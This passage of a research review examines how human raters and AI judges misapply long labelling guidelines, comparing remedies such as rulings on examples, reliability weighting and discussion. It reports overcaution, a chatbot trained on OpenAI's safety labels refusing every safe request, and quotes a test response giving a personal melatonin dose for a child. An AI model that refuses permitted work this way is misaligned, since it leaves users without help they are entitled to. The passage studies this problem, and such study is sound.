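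Weighting votes by rater reliability helped in every row of the table, but often only a little. Part of the gain may come from leaving out disputed pairs, because the method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when the researchers simply pooled the votes. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all ratings at the same position in each list as one person's, and the resulting reliability scores may not describe any real rater.

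Huang, Zong and colleagues also tried a realistic version of Gao and colleagues' filter, removing the MultiPref pairs about which raters were least confident. With DPO, the length-adjusted score rose only from 35.6% to 36.1%, and the unadjusted score fell slightly. Raters' confidence is evidently a much weaker guide to which pairs to remove than an answer key is.

Like removing inconsistent raters, weighting by reliability could penalise the few who apply a clause correctly.

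In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got better results by keeping disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, using one-sentence definitions of qualities such as toxicity. They used DPO to train seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Another AI model scored the results.

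| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on unanimous ratings probably worked poorly in large part because there was so little data. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the 1,761 responses, counting even differences between "agree" and "strongly agree", so requiring unanimity left only about 260. The result for averages is more informative, because averaging gives one label per response, the same as using only the first rater's rating. Training on averages reduced toxicity more than 1.5 times as much as training on the first rater's ratings.

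Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Another possibility is that averaging cancels random errors while preserving how strongly people felt, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rating scale also made a difference. Training on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point one, and the two-point version also had less data because it left out neutral ratings. Still, developers who ask raters how strongly they prefer a response and then keep only the winner may be discarding useful information. The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035.

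These participants were mostly giving their own views. If raters were instead applying a guideline and most of them missed a clause, keeping every label wouldn't correct their mistake, but it would at least record that some raters applied the clause.

A comparison can also discard responses that raters found acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three responses and three raters per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority approval, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one of them. Responses in the third position won on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73.

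The 79% mainly reflects how readily raters approved responses, and doesn't show that they agreed about which ones deserved approval. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. Chua and colleagues give better evidence in the raters' written reasons, some of which describe a sensible local or cultural reading behind a discarded response.

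The researchers did not train a model, and they told participants that there was no single correct answer. Their point still applies to guidelines when both responses comply, because a forced choice between them produces a label that looks exactly like one marking a broken rule.

### OpenAI's safety labels

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a model trained on human labels failed to learn the intended policy. The OpenAI researchers wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests briefly and politely but answer safe ones, including those on sensitive subjects. The raters knew the policy and had been labelling similar prompts for several months. They rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines.

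The first model trained with these labels refused every safe request in the researchers' evaluation. It also got a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the problem to their instructions, which asked raters to collect a varied set of responses but did not say how often the set for a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal with a low rating. Across the data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one, and the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

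To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal. The next model no longer refused everything.

The raters may have scored every response correctly, but the data had too few comparisons in which refusing a safe request was marked as worse. The previous section's calculations show the same risk for rare clauses.

Mu and colleagues then compared the corrected human labels with a method that scores responses against explicit rules. They broke the policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". An AI model estimated whether each statement was true of a response, and they added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. People labelled just 518 responses to help tune the AI model's instructions.

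Members of the research team, who did not know which model had written which response, judged the results:

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based scores | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on the human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. It did worse on the combined score than the model trained with no safety data. A developer who cared much more about forbidden content than about needless refusals could still reasonably prefer it.

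In a separate test with smaller models, adding the rule-based scores to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16%. The rules could therefore correct some of what the model had learned from the raters' data.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from rater error. The two methods also used different example responses in an earlier stage of training, and the rule-based scores acted directly on the model, while the raters' judgements reached it through a reward model. The policy was simplified, covering four subject areas with rules that are easy to check. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a task such as writing a good essay would be much harder to break down into such rules.

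### From one clause to a model's behaviour

No published study appears to have traced the effect of a specific guideline clause through raters' labels to a trained model's behaviour. Mu and colleagues come closest, connecting a gap in the instructions to a shortage of certain labels, then to the reward model's scores, and finally to a chatbot that refused everything. But the gap concerned which responses to collect, and the raters had not misapplied a clause.

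They also mention raters who preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The raters shared this specific error, but they don't report whether a model trained on those labels gave US numbers to people in other countries.

The last step in the argument, that a model will fail to follow a clause raters often miss, is therefore an inference. It is plausible, because models learn from the labels they get and the simulations show that shared errors survive training, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

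An experiment could measure how raters' labelling errors affect a trained model. Raters and the guideline's writers would label the same preference pairs, including several hundred where clause 3 decides the answer. The researchers would train one model on the raters' labels and another on the writers' labels, then ask both about medicine for babies. A third model, trained on the writers' labels for the clause 3 pairs and the raters' labels for the rest, would show whether errors on that clause alone explained any difference between the first two.

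## Trials of better guidelines and of adjudication

If raters keep missing a clause, a developer can change the guideline or change what happens when raters disagree. Researchers have tried both, mostly in small studies of tasks simpler than preference labelling. Pictures and precise rules helped in the earlier experiments. Other trials identified the items that confused raters and used them to revise the guideline.

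### Rulings on examples that raters find

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tests a three-stage procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers first read a draft instruction, search the web for images it doesn't clearly cover, and give each image a short tag naming the problem. The requester, the person who wants the labels, then rules "yes" or "no" on some of these examples. The rulings go into the guideline, and other workers do the labelling.

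The draft instruction in the pilot was "Is there a dog in this image?" One worker sent in a photograph of a Chihuahua, tagged "toy dog". The researchers had thought a toy dog was a child's toy, and learned from this worker that the term also covers small breeds. They then tested the question "Is there a toy dog in this image?" for a requester who wanted only small breeds. Raters who saw only the question labelled 69% of the images correctly, compared with 91% for raters who also saw a list of tags with the requester's rulings.

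Another worker submitted a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised a television personality called Dog the Bounty Hunter.

The full experiment had six tasks, made from three questions with two possible meanings each:

| What raters saw besides the question | Average accuracy | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 47.8% | 92.9% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 78.1% | 59.0% | 96.0% |
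| Images of ambiguous cases, with rulings | 85.8% | 68.5% | 93.5% |
| Tags for ambiguous cases, with rulings | 89.3% | 79.0% | 96.9% |
| Both images and tags | 88.6% | 81.8% | 96.6% |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because most careful requesters would include some examples anyway. Choosing ambiguous cases instead of random ones added about 11 points when raters saw tags. Words did slightly better than pictures here, unlike in the surgical experiment, where raters had trouble seeing the instruments. Raters shown a photograph of a statue have to work out which feature matters, whereas they can read the category directly from a tag such as "inanimate objects".

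Raters could extend some rulings to new cases. In one task, the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, but not toys or statues. Raters who had seen a ruling against robot dogs also rejected stuffed toys, although no ruling mentioned them, and accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100%. Wolves and foxes remained harder. Judging from the percentages, raters labelled them correctly 10 times out of 27 with no examples, 4 times with random examples and 20 times with tags. On another group of ambiguous images, which matched none of the rulings, accuracy fell from 89% to 80%, a difference of four judgements in 45 that may be due to chance.

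The test favoured the procedure because the researchers acted as the requester and some of the test images came from the workers' own search for ambiguous cases. The rulings therefore covered many of the difficulties in the test. Nine people labelled each image under each version. Part of the gain came from telling raters what the requester wanted, as with the full rules in the experiment by Laux and colleagues.

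Searching for ambiguous cases is cheap but not very productive. Fifteen workers searching independently found four distinct kinds of ambiguity, and six of their submissions missed the point of the task. Fifteen workers who could see what others had already found identified six kinds. A developer could similarly ask preference raters for prompts that the guideline doesn't settle, such as one from a parent who never gives the child's age.

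### Saying when a clause applies

Raters can understand what a clause requires and still disagree about whether it applies. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while building an AI system that checks chatbots against regulations, described in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*. Three of the paper's co-authors independently judged 75 items, each pairing an interaction with one criterion. They answered "yes" if the chatbot met the criterion, "no" if it didn't, and "not applicable" if the criterion was irrelevant to the interaction.

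In the first round, the raters saw the criterion but not the conditions under which the regulation applies. Pairs of raters agreed on 65% to 73% of items, with kappas from 0.49 to 0.60. The AI model that drafted the official labels had those conditions in its instructions. Its answers differed from the most common answer on 18 items, and in 12 of these a person had answered "not applicable" where the model answered "no".

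The same three people then relabelled 35 disputed items with two extra pieces of text beside each one, a trigger and an obligation. Clause 3 of the invented health guideline would look like this:

- **Trigger:** the medicine is for a child under two.
- **Obligation:** the response gives no dose and sends the user to a pharmacist or doctor.

With this text in view, the three pairs of raters had kappas of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.91. The paper doesn't report first-round agreement on the same 35 items, but it can be calculated. The raters had agreed unanimously on the other 40, so all their first-round disagreements were among the 35, and each pair had agreed on only 26% to 43% of those items.

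Some of that improvement would have happened without the new text. The researchers chose these items because the raters had disagreed, and Abercrombie and colleagues found that people often change their answers the second time. The raters were also co-authors who had seen the items before. The rise is probably too large to come from relabelling alone, but measuring how much the conditions added would require a second group to relabel the items without them.

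The raters still agreed less with the official labels than with one another, even though the AI model that assigned those labels had worked from the same conditions. Their kappas with the model were between 0.57 and 0.61. All three raters rejected the model's label on five items, so some of the remaining gap may be due to errors in the official labels.

### A guide for one project

Agreement was very low in the first reliability study of RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging bias in clinical trials. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials*, tried to improve agreement within one review, on cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first applied the tool to five trials as a calibration exercise. The team then wrote a guide to answering RoB 2's questions for this condition and treatment.

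| | Kappa for the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Five trials, before the guide | −0.15 |
| Same five trials, with the guide | 0.11 |
| Eleven other trials, with the guide | 0.42 |

Only the first two rows cover the same trials. The raters barely agreed on those, even with the guide. The higher figure comes from different trials, which may have been easier, and from raters who had by then practised and compared notes. The study had no group that practised without a guide.

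The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Calibration and writing took about 40 hours, which is a lot for a review of 16 trials but very little for a company about to collect hundreds of thousands of preference labels.

In *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023) report that over 19 months as Cochrane editors they often saw users misapply RoB 2 despite detailed general guidance, webinars and answers to common questions. For example, users judged a whole study when the tool calls for a judgement on one numerical result. A local guide may help because it covers the questions that come up in one set of trials, so raters don't have to work out how general advice applies.

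Customised guidance does not improve every judgement. In *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues had seven reviewers assess studies without random assignment, using two related tools, before and after training with customised guidance. Agreement on the overall verdict rose for both tools, but agreement on whether a study had correctly classified who received which treatment dropped from moderate to slight. The time per study fell from 48 minutes to 36 with one tool and rose from 37 to 41 with the other. New guidance can apparently make raters less consistent on a question they had been answering fairly consistently, although this study also lacked a comparison group.

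Adding a ruling for every difficult case eventually makes guidelines harder to use. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) describes a project on search results that began with specific instructions and examples for each level of relevance. Workers complained about the amount of reading and were unsure which definition fitted a page. The researchers clarified one corner case after another, but each new batch of pages produced more. They finally switched to very short instructions with four plainly named labels, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant".

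Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn that an overly detailed guideline is hard to remember and can lower agreement and slow raters down. They recommend that experts independently label some items using a draft of the guideline, and that its writers revise it until the experts agree reasonably well. They give this advice in a position paper and did not test it.

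Putting only the relevant conditions beside each item, as Pitis and colleagues did, avoids some of this burden, but someone has to choose those conditions. If that person overlooks the child's age in the paracetamol prompt, the rater won't see clause 3.

### One rule per question, or fewer labels

Raters for DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow had an even narrower task, judging only whether a conversation broke one stated rule. According to Pitis and colleagues, Sparrow had 23 rules, and its reward model took the text of each rule as input and estimated separately how likely a response was to break it.

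When raters see only one rule at a time, they don't have to remember the others, and the developer knows which rule each label concerns. The drawback is the number of questions, since checking both responses in a preference pair against all 23 rules would take 46 judgements.

Exceptions make the splitting harder. A rater asked only about clause 2 of the health guideline would approve the packet dose for a thirteen-month-old, because the exception is in clause 3. The developer would have to rewrite the two clauses as self-contained questions, such as "Does the response give a dose for a child under two?" Pitis and colleagues point out that a checker working from such questions covers the original rule only as well as the questions do.

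Sparrow used this method earlier but did not test it, because it had no comparison group that judged all the rules at once. The two recent studies that found high agreement on narrow questions had no such group either.

Reducing the number of possible answers also simplifies the rater's task. The OntoNotes project, which labelled a large collection of text with the meanings of ambiguous words, merged similar word senses until raters agreed about 90% of the time. Merging raises agreement because raters who would have chosen different but closely related senses now give the same label.

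However, the merged labels no longer record the difference. If the health guideline treated infants like everyone else, raters would agree almost perfectly on the paracetamol pair, and the chatbot would learn to give infants the packet dose.

The first-round labels of Pitis and colleagues show how much merging alone can do. The rows below count the same answers in three ways:

| How the labels are grouped | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 1 and 3 | Raters 2 and 3 |
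|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "no" and "not applicable" kept apart | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| "Yes" against the other two | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| "No" against the other two | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Merging "no" with "not applicable" raised every kappa, although nobody changed an answer. This is sensible if a developer only wants to know which responses met a criterion. But someone looking for violations needs the last row, because the merged figures would hide how poorly the raters agreed about them.

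A target such as 90% agreement can encourage developers to merge two labels when they should rewrite the clause that separates them, because both changes raise agreement and merging is quicker. Before merging labels, a developer should check whether any decision depends on the distinction.

### Discussion between raters

Even a good guideline will leave some disputes. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disputes raters can settle by discussing them. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no instructions on what counts as sarcasm. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

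Workers first labelled ten texts alone. A program then put them in groups of three, with one member who disagreed with the other two. The groups exchanged arguments by text chat in two sessions, after which each member privately chose a final label or the answer "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if every member chose the same label. The researchers analysed 308 groups, about a third of which had lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed.

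Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute when members blamed it on a subjective question, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the study's statistical model, if everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of the odds in a group where nobody did. For vague definitions and contradictory evidence, the ratio was a little under a quarter. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group that had failed to agree would be more inclined to call the question subjective, so the causation may run in both directions.

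Disputes were also more likely to end in agreement when some members wrote much more than others. The members who wrote more may have had better arguments, or the rest may have given in. The researchers tried to discourage members from agreeing without being persuaded by offering "irresolvable" as an answer and by hiding the final votes. But they also offered 50 cents for each dispute in which the whole group chose the expert's answer, which gave members a reason to agree.

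Participants' comments suggest that a written definition helps people discuss an answer. One said the answer became clear when the group referred to the definition of living in a place. In the sarcasm task, participants said the lack of instructions was an obstacle. The statistics don't confirm this, since the model showed no significant difference between the tasks after controlling for the other factors.

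Discussion can help when one rater has overlooked a clause or detail that another can point out, but it can't supply a fact missing from the item, such as a child's age that the parent doesn't mention. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a procedure that separates these cases. Raters discuss the items they disagree on, and the outcome becomes a new guideline. If an item is itself ambiguous, the procedure collects more context instead.

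Raters who agree after a discussion may still be wrong. Webber's two students came to agree almost perfectly with each other, but not with the official labels. A better test is whether a discussion improves the labels raters later give on their own. Im's two raters settled what policy compliance meant and then relabelled alone, and their agreement rose by nine points.

Discussion is also slow. Schaekermann and colleagues paid workers $6 each for completing about an hour of work, which covered at most ten disputes. With three workers in a group, each disputed text cost at least $1.80, before bonuses for agreement. That is affordable if the group's decision becomes a rule that saves later raters from having the same argument, but hard to justify if it settles only one label and nobody records the reason.

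Researchers disagree about whether having workers argue over labels is worth the money. Schaekermann and colleagues report that an earlier system, in which workers exchanged written arguments without live discussion, produced better labels than independent labelling under various budgets. Pradhan and colleagues describe apparently the same work as finding that extra labels gave higher accuracy than argument did for a fixed budget.

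### Written reasons and second opinions

Raters can also give reasons without meeting. After simplifying their instructions, McDonnell and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to various searches. They compared three versions of the task, and five people judged each page in each version. In the first, raters gave only a label. In the second, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the third, reviewers saw one rater's label and supporting passage and could confirm or change the label.

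The table reduces the labels to relevant or not relevant. Accuracy means agreement with official labels from TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology.

| Version | Kappa | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of five people combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.61 | 65% | 86% |
| Label and supporting passage | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |
| Reviewers check the label and passage | 0.85 | 85% (with one reviewer) | 96% (with four reviewers) |

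Asking raters for a passage that supported their label improved the labels even when the researchers ignored the passages, presumably because raters read the page more carefully when they had to find evidence in it. Discarding labels whose passages had little in common with other raters' passages further raised the accuracy of five raters combined, from 92% to 96%.

The extra step took experienced workers almost no time: they spent 29 seconds per page with it, compared with 27 without. These workers had judged at least 20 pages each. They made up about 8% of the workers and supplied roughly half the labels. Newcomers took longer to get used to the task.

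The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. If one rater is right on 65% of pages and the majority of five is right on 86%, two raters can agree on at most about 69% of pages. Kappa would then be at most 0.37, well below the 0.61 in the table. The second row has the same problem. Passages probably helped, since all three measures improved.

Reviewers corrected 82% of the first raters' mistakes and introduced no new ones. Their kappa of 0.85 is higher than it would have been if they had worked independently, because all the reviewers of a page started from the same label. When Google tested a two-stage procedure for rating translations, it planted some false error marks among the real ones. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, most raters deleted the false marks, but a minority kept about 80% of them. A developer who relies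 on reviewers could also plant mistakes to find out which reviewers confirm labels without checking them.

For a long guideline, the equivalent would be to ask raters for a clause number along with the passage. A rater who chose the packet dose and cited clause 2 would show what had gone wrong. McDonnell and colleagues saw the value of such a record in their pilot. The workers and one of the researchers agreed with one another but not with the official labels, and nobody could find out why because those labels came without reasons.

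Written reasons should reduce careless errors more than shared misreadings. A rater who has forgotten clause 3 can cite clause 2 in good faith, and a reviewer who has also forgotten clause 3 will accept the reason. The citations would still help the guideline's writers, who could search for infant prompts on which raters cited the wrong clause.

### Weighting raters and adding more of them

If nobody can review individual labels, a developer can still combine them with a more sophisticated method than majority vote. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard one in 1979. It starts with the majority label for each item and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to raters who disagreed less often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

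With two equally common labels and independent errors, the best weight for a rater whose accuracy is a is

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one rater of the first kind can outvote seven of the second. In the web-page study, this method did at least as well as majority voting, but the results were mostly similar.

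The method has no answer key, so it can rate people as reliable when they share an error. Suppose five raters label 100 preference pairs and all agree on 90 of them. The other ten concern infants, and only two of the raters apply clause 3. The three who miss the clause match the majority on every pair, while the two careful raters appear to be wrong 10% of the time, so the method gives the careful raters less weight.

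Adding raters is the simplest remedy. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), a group from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item when comparing two AI models. With 1,000 ratings, for instance, a developer could have ten people rate each of 100 items, or one person rate each of 1,000 items.

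The researchers answered this with a simulation based on five sets of real labels, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. For each item, the simulation draws a probability for every possible label, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The simulated human ratings and the output of model A follow those probabilities, while the output of model B follows slightly altered ones. The researchers checked how reliably a statistical test could tell that A matched people better than B, using 100 to 50,000 ratings in total and 1 to 500 raters per item.

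The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on what the developer wants to measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items generally help to match the majority label, while more raters help to capture the range of opinion. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual one to five.

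Related studies differ on how many ratings each item needs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each document gave more stable results than two ratings for each of half as many documents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took account of each rater's habits across items and concluded that more raters were needed. On one measure, the best number of raters per item for chatbot safety rose from 40 to 100.

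These studies use people's ratings as the standard, so they can't detect when most raters miss a clause. Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, and it makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. In the dog-labelling experiment, when the guideline had only random examples, the majority of nine raters was typically wrong about ambiguous images in two of the six tasks.

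### The remedies compared

Almost none of these trials used preference pairs. Raters judged images, conversations, clinical trials, short texts and web pages one at a time. Sparrow's raters also compared responses, but in a separate task from the questions about rules. The main exceptions are the trials by Huang, Zong and colleagues, who applied reliability weighting to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose training used pairs of paths on a game map.

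In the table, "accuracy" means agreement with the requester's or official labels.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Measured gain | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings on ambiguous examples | Gaps in the guideline and shared misreadings | Average accuracy of 89% with tags, against 78% with random examples | A search by workers, the requester's rulings and a longer guideline | Fair: a controlled experiment, but small and on simple images |
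| Trigger and obligation beside the item | Doubt about whether a clause applies | Agreement of 26–43% before, kappas of 0.73–0.91 after, on 35 disputed items | Writing the conditions and matching them to items | Weak: three co-authors and no comparison group |
| Calibration and a guide for one project | Different readings of general guidance | Kappa from −0.15 to 0.11 on the same five trials, and 0.42 on eleven others | About 40 hours | Weak: four raters and no comparison group |
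| One rule per question | Forgotten or skipped clauses | No direct comparison | A separate judgement for every rule | A precedent only |
| Merged labels | Distinctions raters can't make reliably | Kappas from 0.49–0.60 to 0.72–0.82 | The loss of the distinction | Clear for agreement, but no evidence of more correct labels |
| Discussion | Overlooked clauses and details | Agreement from 65% to 74% when two raters settled one definition and relabelled alone | At least $1.80 per disputed text in a trial with groups of three | Weak for the gain, fair for which disputes people can settle |
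| Supporting passages | Careless reading | Accuracy of five raters from 86% to 92% | About two seconds per page for experienced workers | Fair: a large trial, but its figures conflict |
| Review by other raters | Individual mistakes | Accuracy of five people from 92% to 96%, compared with passages alone | Reviewers' time, and checks on the reviewers | Fair, with the same conflict in the figures |
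| Reliability weighting | Random errors and unreliable raters | Little over majority voting on web pages; an AI model's test score from 35.6% to 38.3% with DPO on MultiPref | Computation only | Fair for random errors, but it can reinforce shared ones |
| More raters per item | Random errors | More reliable comparisons of AI models, often with more than ten raters | Rises with every rater | Good simulations, but none that tests a shared error |

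## AI models as readers of the same guidelines

Berlin and Swanda found that their AI models disagreed with one another less often than their human raters did. They propose using models to apply long guidelines because a model can reread the whole text for every item. This should prevent most errors if raters go wrong mainly by forgetting or skipping clauses. But recent tests show that AI models can apply rules inconsistently even when they are given every rule.

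### One rule or all 57

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model applies a rule the same way alone and in a long list. The 57 one-line rules came from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec and included "Be warm" and "Do not encourage self-harm". Six AI models checked each of 500 chatbot responses against one rule at a time and then against all 57 together. The researchers repeated every check five times.

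The models answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a response broke the rules. If a model answered "yes" for any single rule, its answer for the full list should also have been "yes". If it answered "unsure" for at least one rule and "yes" for none, its answer for the full list should have been "unsure". The researchers called a model inconsistent whenever its answer for the full list differed from the one its separate answers implied.

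With only two rules, the models were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of responses. The rate rose with the number of rules for every model, reaching 40–80% with all 57. The table gives the rates for the full list under three prompts:

| Model | Asked only for a verdict | Told to consider every rule first | Required to write a verdict on every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75% | 72% | 66% |
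| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 51% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 58% | 62% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 41% | 40% |

In one test conversation, a parent worn out by bedtime struggles asks whether melatonin is safe for their ten-year-old and wants a yes or no, without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose of 0.5 to 3 mg, and says it would probably try it for a few weeks if it were the parent.

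Rule 1 requires chatbots to provide information without giving regulated advice. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked a response against this rule alone, it found a violation, because the response gave specific doses and a personal recommendation about a child's medicine. It found no violations when it checked the response against all 57 rules. According to a summary of its reasoning, it considered whether the response was regulated advice, but then turned to whether the dose was accurate and treated the lack of any suggestion to consult a paediatrician as a minor concern at most.

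The model had not overlooked the rule, so rereading the guideline would not have prevented this. It may have shifted from assessing whether the response gave regulated advice to assessing whether the advice was sound, much as human raters sometimes answer an easier question than the one they were given. However, the summary may not fully reflect how the model reached its verdict.

Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when they appeared in the full list, and the rate was almost always lower. Many of the largest drops were for rules about style, but models also flagged fewer violations of "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", which OpenAI does not let developers or users override.

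When models had to write a verdict on every rule, their overall verdict nearly always followed from those verdicts, but they read individual rules more leniently.

The rise in inconsistency with the number of rules is weaker evidence that long lists cause leniency, because more rules also create more chances for a mismatch. If a list of two rules had a 10% chance of producing a mismatch, and every further rule added the same independent risk, a list of 57 rules would produce at least one 95% of the time. Liao and colleagues showed that random variation between repeated answers does not explain the rise, but steady differences could still add up as the list grows. The comparison of individual rules inside and outside the full list is better evidence that context changes how models read them.

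The more lenient verdict may be right. A model that checks only "Be creative" might reasonably mark down a plain factual answer, but accept it when "Be clear and direct" is also on the list. Courts also read the provisions of a law together. The researchers accept this, but object that the model decides which rule matters more without the knowledge of the people who wrote the rules. They had no correct labels to show which verdicts were right. In the melatonin case the stricter verdict seems better, since no other rule on the list excuses a personal recommendation about a child's medicine.

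### Prompting, training and rewriting the rules

Telling models to consider every rule before answering significantly reduced inconsistency for three of the six models and made no significant difference for the others. Requiring a written verdict on every rule helped three models but made two worse. Adding OpenAI's ranking of the rules by authority also helped three and made two worse.

Training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the full list matched the one implied by its verdicts on individual rules. Inconsistency on new responses fell from 71% to 38%, and the model changed only 4% of its individual verdicts. The same training made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, more consistent, but that model then almost always reported a violation. If a model is too strict when it checks rules one at a time, this training will make it too strict about the full list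 too. The researchers say training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.

The researchers also kept the judging model fixed and used AI to rewrite the rules. One AI agent searched for cases that the rules left ambiguous, while another revised the wording. The two best revisions removed the inconsistency on 18% and 21% of new responses and introduced it on 4%.

Both revisions added instructions for resolving conflicts between rules, but one puts a block of safety and legal rules first, while the other puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of them. OpenAI's own ranking does not let users override its most important safety rules. Liao and colleagues consider both revisions valid readings of an unranked list, and advise people to check any rules rewritten this way. A developer who looked only at consistency could easily adopt the wrong revision.

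### How much disagreement comes from the text

AI models also disagree with one another when they apply the same guideline. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's complete Model Spec and had them judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Fleiss' kappa among the three models was 0.42.

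| Pair of models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 68% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% |

Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48% of the responses, compared with about 36% for each of the other two. But it was not always the strictest, and the researchers concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles rather than from oversights. They don't report how many cases they checked or how they separated the two causes. The three cases they describe in detail have different explanations:

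- **An undefined requirement.** A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the requirement to be factually accurate.
- **A possible oversight.** A chatbot explained a simplified method for assessing loan applications. o3 objected that financial advice needed a disclaimer. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the response as educational, and its published reasoning doesn't mention the clause on regulated advice, so it may have missed that clause.
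- **Conflicting clauses.** A chatbot refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a clause that allows polite objections to some requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet cited one that lets users transform their own material.

These models had the full text available every time and could not get tired, but each pair still disagreed on 23–32% of the responses. Raters can therefore disagree often under a long guideline even without fatigue or forgetting. Some of the disagreement between human raters probably also comes from the text, and more training or shorter shifts would not remove it.

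The figures can't show how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the guidelines. AI models also make mistakes, which would make the text look more ambiguous than it is. They may also agree on a clause that people would interpret differently, which would make the text look clearer than it is. The researchers wrote their test prompts to bring different values into conflict, so ordinary conversations would probably cause less disagreement. *SpecEval*'s human raters agreed even less when judging one statement at a time, but their sample was small.

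Having people and several AI models label the same items would give a better estimate. If both groups disagreed among themselves on an item, the guideline would be the first thing to check. If people disagreed but the models all gave the label the guideline's writers wanted, the human raters would be more likely to have made mistakes.

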